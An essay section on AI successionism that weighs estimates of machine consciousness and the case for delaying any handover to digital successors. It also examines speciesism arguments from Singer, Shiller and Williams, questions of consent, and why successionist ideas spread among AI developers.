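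Most estimates so far give language models a low chance of being conscious, but one well above zero. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) combined thirteen views of what consciousness depends on with expert judgements about what particular systems can do. It found that the evidence was against 2024 language models being conscious, though not decisively, and strongly favoured consciousness in chickens. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the philosopher David Chalmers gave the language models of the time a less than ten percent chance of being conscious, but gave considerably higher odds to more elaborate successors.

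Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, show how much such figures depend on theory. They sort theories of consciousness by what each takes to be decisive:

- how a system behaves
- what it computes
- how its physical parts affect one another
- whether it maintains itself as a living body does
- how it interacts with its surroundings

For each of the five levels, they multiply the probability that the level is decisive by the probability that the system has what the level requires. They then add the results to get an overall probability.

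With equal weight on all five levels, a generous reading of the evidence about current language models gives 0.397 and a sceptical reading gives 0.005. The generous result rises to 0.793 if most of the weight goes to behaviour and computation, and falls to 0.099 if most goes to living bodies and their surroundings. Chandaria and colleagues chose these inputs as illustrations and warn against treating the results as a measured range.

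Chandaria and colleagues also provide the best defence of Page's lack of concern. Many of the features they treat as indicators of consciousness, such as a model of oneself and the ability to monitor one's own thinking, are also useful for general intelligence. More capable AI may therefore be more likely to be conscious, even if nobody intends this. The researchers admit that the overlap could exist only because they chose indicators that suit intelligent creatures. And if consciousness requires a living body, making a language model larger brings it no closer to being conscious.

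Asking AIs whether they are conscious won't settle the question. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) points out that developers train current models to imitate human speech, including the way people talk about their experiences, so a model can describe an inner life by playing a role. Low estimates of the chance that current models are conscious don't show that successors would feel nothing, since successors may work differently. Conscious successors might also be miserable. Chandaria and colleagues cite the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's warning that conscious AIs, which people could copy and run at high speed, might suffer on an unprecedented scale.

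### Whether to wait

Faggella answers these worries by saying that only a worthy successor should inherit the future. That resolves them in principle, but it means giving up the claim that free digital minds will almost certainly do good. Alexander takes a similar position in the Astral Codex Ten essay. He can imagine successors he would accept, with their own art and politics and fond memories of humans, but he thinks they "won't appear by default". Making them would take the same work as making AI that people could trust with the decision.

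The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has also considered whether an unaligned AI might be a good successor. According to *Thinking About Morally Valuable Unaligned AI*, he concluded that an aligned AI would still be preferable. One reason to agree is that handing over the future is probably irreversible, and people with an aligned AI can still do it later.

A hypothetical example shows how the odds affect the choice. Suppose that a future with good successors is worth 100, a human future is worth 10 and a failed succession is worth 0. If succession today has a 40 percent chance of going well, it is worth 0.4 × 100 = 40, or four times as much as the human future. But suppose that waiting would raise the chance to 80 percent, with a 5 percent risk of losing everything in the meantime. Waiting is then worth 0.95 × 0.8 × 100 = 76, so even someone who values good successors ten times as much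 as a human future should wait.

A much smaller improvement would be enough. With a 5 percent risk, waiting is the better choice if it raises the chance of success above about 42 percent.

Supporters of speed can reply that 5 percent is far too low. While careful people wait, there could be a nuclear war or an engineered plague, or someone careless could build the successor first. Waiting might also require a dangerous amount of political power. Tegmark thinks only a global totalitarian state could make the whole world give up a powerful technology, because countries that kept it would eventually become rich and strong enough to take over. That worry is fair, even if a temporary delay might require less power.

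The dangers of waiting would have to be very large to change the answer, though. If waiting still raises the chance of success to 80 percent, the two choices are equal only when the total risk reaches 50 percent, since 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 = 40. Delay would therefore have to ruin about 47 percent of the futures that survive the original 5 percent risk.

It is easier to doubt that waiting would raise the chance of success. Time helps only if people use it to learn how to build better successors and recognise them. If they spend it racing to train more capable models, the odds could get worse.

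The calculation also changes for someone as confident as Tegmark's digital utopians. A person who thinks succession today has a 95 percent chance of going well values it at 95. Waiting at a 5 percent risk could at most match that, and only by making success certain. The case for hurrying therefore depends on being almost certain that succession would go well now, and neither the evolutionary argument nor the evidence from current models justifies that much confidence.

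## Is it a prejudice to favour humans?

Suppose people waited until they could build digital minds that were certainly conscious, kind to one another and much happier than humans. Worries that AI might turn everything into paper clips or feign its values would no longer count against letting such minds take over. Anyone who still objected would have to explain what was wrong with a future full of good lives that were not human. A digital utopian might reply that the objection was speciesist, as Page did to Musk.

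### The charge of speciesism

The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word in 1970 to criticise the way people treat animals, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous. Singer, in *All Animals Are Equal* (reprinted in 1989), starts from the campaigns of black Americans, women and other groups for equality and argues that the same principle covers animals. A pig's pain counts as much as a similar human pain. Pigs don't need the vote, because they have no interest in voting, but people may not discount the interests pigs do have. Applied to digital minds, the argument runs as follows:

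1. It is a prejudice to give a being's interests less weight because of a trait that has no bearing on how much those interests matter to it.
2. Species is such a trait, and so is having a mind that runs on silicon.
3. It is therefore a prejudice to give a conscious machine's interests less weight because it is not human.

The conclusion is about how to treat conscious machines, not whether anyone should build them, let alone whether humans should make way for them.

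### Shiller's case for replacement

*In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), by the philosopher Derek Shiller, gives the fullest argument for that further step. Shiller assumes that people will be able to build minds like ours in every way that matters morally, and that it will be fairly easy to leave out cruelty, ageing and disease. He relies on what he calls the Future Beneficence Principle, under which people should greatly improve the well-being of future generations if they can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who those generations are.

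Shiller defends the principle with the example of a country that grows rich by polluting and whose descendants suffer for it. The policy also affects who meets whom, and so who is born. The people who suffer would not exist without it, so if their lives are worth living, it has not made them worse off. Most people still think the policy is wrong. Shiller infers that it is wrong because the country chose a future with less well-being over one with more, regardless of who lives in each. If so, there is an equal reason to choose a future with more well-being.

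Shiller argues that artificial beings would live better than humans and wouldn't need farmland. He concludes that once people can make them, humanity should arrange its own extinction and leave them the planet's resources. He rules out force and suicide, and he would not stop anyone from having children. Each generation would be smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial offspring for company. He leaves open whether arranging this extinction is a duty or only the decent thing to do.

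He also answers several objections. To those who think a life without struggle is shallow, he replies that designers could include whatever struggles make a life better, and that humans are unlikely to have ended up with the ideal amount by luck. He argues that improving humans instead would be harder than designing new minds from scratch, and that improved humans would still need food. He thinks replacing humans need not reduce diversity, because artificial minds could vary more than humans do and a token number of humans could remain in small communities.

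That last concession matters more than Shiller suggests. His calculation is about one crowded planet, but Page reportedly wanted digital life to spread through a galaxy of more than a hundred billion stars, where eight billion people would be a token number. Shiller could reply that the Earth alone would still hold a great many happy digital minds. But his principle also requires that humans lose comparatively little, and he counts extinction as a small loss if the last generation is comfortable. People who care about having grandchildren, or about keeping a religion or a craft alive, would not consider that loss small.

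Danaher's argument in *Why we should create artificial offspring* partly supports Shiller. He argues that human lives can gain meaning from the prospect of human-like lives continuing after them, and that artificial offspring could provide this. But this is a reason to create digital minds, which people can do without disappearing.

Shiller admits that readers may treat his argument as a *reductio*, meaning a demonstration that at least one of its premises must be false because together they lead to an absurd conclusion. He gives them further reason to do so in a footnote, where he says it is about as plausible that people should also replace all animal life on Earth. The premise to doubt is the principle, because the pollution case shows that the well-being of future generations counts for a lot, whoever they turn out to be, but not that it outweighs everything else people care about.

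### Three claims that people call speciesist

The charge of speciesism can be an answer to any of these claims:

- Silicon minds have no moral standing, whatever they feel.
- Humans may give some priority to their own kind.
- Humans may refuse to be replaced.

Singer's argument refutes the claim that silicon minds have no moral standing. If a machine really suffers, it is hard to see why its suffering should matter less because of the material it runs on.

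Putting humans first can still be defensible even if AIs matter just as much. A mother who knows that her neighbours' children matter as much as her own still feeds her own first, and hardly anyone accuses her of denying that the others have moral standing.

Even someone who gives humans no priority can refuse to be replaced. If everyone's interests count equally, then so do the interests of living people in staying alive and raising families. Minds that nobody has built yet have no interests to neglect. Shiller would say that there is still a reason to create the happiest possible beings, but that is a controversial view about which future to create, and a person can reject it without being prejudiced against anyone.

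### Is there a point of view of the universe?

Sutton asks people to judge succession from the point of view of the universe. The philosopher Bernard Williams thought the universe has no point of view. In *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published after his death, he accepts that it would be silly to think the universe ranks humans above other creatures, but argues that people who favour humans need only think that humans matter more to *us*.

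Critics of speciesism usually base moral importance on traits such as self-awareness and rationality. Bernard Williams asks why those traits should count when being human does not. Critics could answer that people value these traits, but people value humanity too. If they answer instead that the world is simply better for containing the traits, Williams suspects that they are again assuming a cosmic judge of what matters.

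Sigal Samuel makes a similar argument in Vox. When successionists say that a more valuable species should take our place, she asks who it would be more valuable to, since value is "always value to someone". She doesn't think this means keeping humans exactly as they are. She points out that humans have always changed, and that the switch to farming reshaped their jaws.

The problem with Samuel's argument is that the successors' lives would also be valuable to them if they were conscious, and nothing in her premise ranks the human point of view above theirs. Shiller's argument doesn't depend on a cosmic judge either. Pain is bad for whoever feels it, and kind people treat that as a reason to help. Bernard Williams himself calls concern for other animals part of a humane outlook. Shiller can therefore present his argument as an appeal to human kindness. His opponents can answer that kindness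 is only one of the things humans value, and that it has never required a whole people to die out so that happier strangers could have their land.

Bernard Williams also attacks the idea, popular with utilitarians, of an impartial observer who takes in everyone's suffering equally. He says a being who felt all that suffering would want to destroy the planet. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, quotes Singer's complaint that Williams's observer feels all the pain in the world and none of the happiness. Grau replies that nobody could bear so much suffering and stay sane, whatever pleasures came with it. Grau may be right, but people can compare two futures without feeling every pain in them, as governments do when they decide where to build a hospital.

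### Loyalty and racism

Bernard Williams imagines aliens who are benevolent, reasonable, and better than humans at running peaceful societies. They offer to remove human prejudices painlessly, along with as much of human culture as that requires. He asks whether opponents of speciesism would side with the aliens on principle. He says that anyone who resisted would be acting out of loyalty to their species, and that people already rely on this moral idea whenever they give someone special consideration just for being human.

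The AI researcher Nina Panickssery compares favouring humans to loving one's family. She would not kill or sterilise her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them, and she feels the same way about humanity. She doesn't claim that biological humans have special objective value, which she thinks would be hard to defend. She would accept enormous changes to the species, provided that each generation gave rise to the next and welcomed it.

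Panickssery's comparison gets much of its force from the killing and sterilising, which would be wrong even if the victims were strangers. Shiller proposes neither. His plan is more like a family choosing to have no children and leaving its money to people who will enjoy it more. People also love their relatives as individuals, and nobody alive knows the humans of the year 3000. But people care about groups that will outlast everyone they know. The last speakers of a language may grieve for it even if every parent freely chose to raise children in another one, and few people would call that grief a prejudice. Her comparison shows that it is reasonable to want humanity to continue, but not that everyone has to want it.

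The most serious worry about loyalty is that racists appeal to it too. Bernard Williams argues that when racists have had to justify themselves, they have usually made up facts about other people's intelligence or character, whereas "it's a human being" works as a reason without such support. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu, whose criticisms Grau discusses, answers that racists could stop making up facts and say that race itself is what matters to them. He is right, and that would not make them any less racist. Williams also says that animals, unlike oppressed humans, will never ask for a justification, but this contrast fails for digital minds because a conscious machine could ask for one.

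A better way to tell acceptable loyalty from racism is to look at what each permits. Parents may spend money on their own children that would do more good elsewhere, but they may not rob other people's children. A small nation may resist absorption by a large one, but it may not enslave its own minorities. Loyalty to humanity would be as ugly as racism if people used it to excuse tormenting conscious machines, but using it to justify refusing to die out is very different.

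Some white nationalists also say they are resisting replacement, but the immigrants they complain about want to live in the same country as equals and don't stop anyone else from living or having children. Humans would have just as little to complain about if they merely became a minority among digital minds that respected their rights. Loyalty can justify refusing extinction, but it can't justify demanding to stay in the majority for ever.

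Singer is less sympathetic to loyalty of any kind. In the passage Grau quotes, he says that if a fair and well-informed judge found that removing humanity was the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, people should reject their "tribal" instincts and accept the verdict. He thinks it far-fetched that a judge would ever find this. His example is also about preventing misery, while Shiller wants to add happiness. It is much less plausible that people must give up everything to add happiness than to prevent misery.

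Savulescu also objects that species is an arbitrary distinction, because it is defined by chromosomes and who can breed with whom. He imagines people discovering that half the population is made of silicon, and thinks they probably wouldn't mind much. Grau agrees, but says this is because the ordinary idea of a human being is older and richer than the biologist's, and the silicon half would still fit it. His reply shows that loyalty to humanity need not depend on DNA. But if people made of silicon can count as human, perhaps Moravec's mind children could too, and then humanity might continue without any biological humans.

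### What a successor would have to carry on

In an essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander judges AI successors by their traits instead of their ancestry. He hopes a successor would have consciousness, individuality, art, science, philosophy and curiosity. Even an AI whose only goal was making paper clips would study physics, since that would help it make more of them, but it would have no use for philosophy. These criteria let a person reject a successor that lacks these traits without mentioning species, but they give no reason to reject one that has them all.

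Alexander notices this but would still resist in some cases. He imagines an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take the Earth. The aliens are more advanced than humans and have hopes and dreams, but he would fight them, and he bets that even Page would. He also asks whether it would have been racist for Native Americans to object to English colonists wiping them out. In his view, the rights to life, liberty and property come before any comparison of whose civilisation is better. This is a good answer to the charge of prejudice, because aliens could claim the same rights against a human fleet. But it doesn't address Shiller's position, since he would not use force, and Alexander says he would be most willing to accept that kind of replacement.

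Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, value humanity more highly but would still accept a successor in some circumstances. They hold that humans collectively have "absolute intrinsic value" as sentient, conscious and rational beings, and that the universe would lose something if they disappeared, so people should try to prevent extinction. But if a slow disaster such as climate change or an incurable virus made extinction likely, humanity could prepare robots that imitated people and kept their memories and culture. Lavazza and Vilaça think even robots without feelings would preserve part of what was valuable, and might one day restart life from chemicals.

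They locate human value in sentience, consciousness and reason, which machines could in principle share. That lends Shiller some support. But they compare successors with nothing, while he compares them with living humans. A woman might well want a stranger to have her house if she were dying without heirs, but that gives the stranger no claim to it while she and her children are living there.

### Who would decide?

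Creating digital minds might be fine if it left everyone else alone, just as parents don't need their neighbours' permission to have a child. But parents can't give the child their neighbours' house, and replacing humanity would affect about eight billion people, most of whom have probably never heard of successionism.

Shiller says the replacement should be voluntary. If 99 percent of people agreed to have artificial children instead of biological ones, the other 1 percent would still number about eighty million, and their descendants could fill the planet again. A voluntary replacement would therefore almost certainly leave humans around, unless someone overrode or deceived the people who refused. Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, also says that force and trickery are the main ways replacement could happen. Digital minds could also replace people more slowly, by outcompeting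 them until few can afford to raise children. That might involve no violence, but few people would have agreed to it.

A few developers might make the choice for everyone. Over drinks after Faggella's symposium, Samuel sat next to a researcher from a major AI company who thought it would be okay if no humans survived. He said AIs had learned from human writing, so the human spirit would live on in them. He is free to think so, but other people have not given him the authority to decide whether their grandchildren exist. Lavazza and Vilaça also ask who could decide if people don't all agree. They suggest letting an algorithm choose which human traits to pass on, but somebody would still have to choose the algorithm.

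Consent matters most before anyone builds conscious machines. Once such machines exist, they have interests, and a vote to switch them off would be no more legitimate than a majority's vote to kill a minority.

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Sixty-four percent wanted companies either never to build superhuman AI or to wait until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5 percent wanted development to go as fast as possible. The institute is not a neutral party, since Tegmark heads it.

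The 64 percent figure comes from a question about whether and when to develop superhuman AI, so it does not measure opposition to successionism. Someone could want to wait for proof of safety and then welcome a successor. A more relevant question asked people to rate reasons against developing advanced AI, and replacement and extinction were among the top ones. Even a poll on replacement could not show whether favouring humans is a prejudice, since majorities have held many prejudices. Such a poll would still matter for consent, because the people answering are the ones who would be replaced.

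### Why successionist ideas spread

Even if most people dislike the idea of replacement, it appeals to some of those building AI. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thinks this is because it relieves an uncomfortable tension. Many developers know the arguments that AI could be catastrophic, yet they work every day to make it more capable, and nearly everyone wants to think well of themselves. They may also be sad that machines will surpass them, afraid that history will judge them badly, and used to thinking of technological progress as good. Successionism makes all this easier to live with because it lets them see a possible catastrophe as a noble achievement.

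According to Kulveit, the ideology can arise without anyone inventing it on purpose. People recombine ideas that are already popular, such as guilt about the environment, the fight against prejudice and the picture of AIs as our children, and the most comforting combinations spread furthest. He adds that chatbots may also spread some of these ideas, since a chatbot that seems conscious can win people's sympathy.

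Kulveit's explanation is plausible, but he offers no survey or experiment to show that developers who feel the tension most are more likely to become successionists. He thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but says his explanation does not depend on whether successionism is true. A commenter on the essay objected that it is bad form to psychoanalyse opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same essay about people who worry about AI safety. Shiller, on the other side, similarly attributes resistance to his thesis to creatures' attachment to their own existence.

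People can believe true things for bad reasons. Jealousy may lead a man to believe that his rival's bridge is unsafe, and he may still be right. Motives matter more when someone offers no argument, as when a developer just has a strong feeling that humanity's time is over, and that feeling also makes his job easier to live with. But Shiller sets out his premises one by one, and readers can test them without knowing why he holds them.
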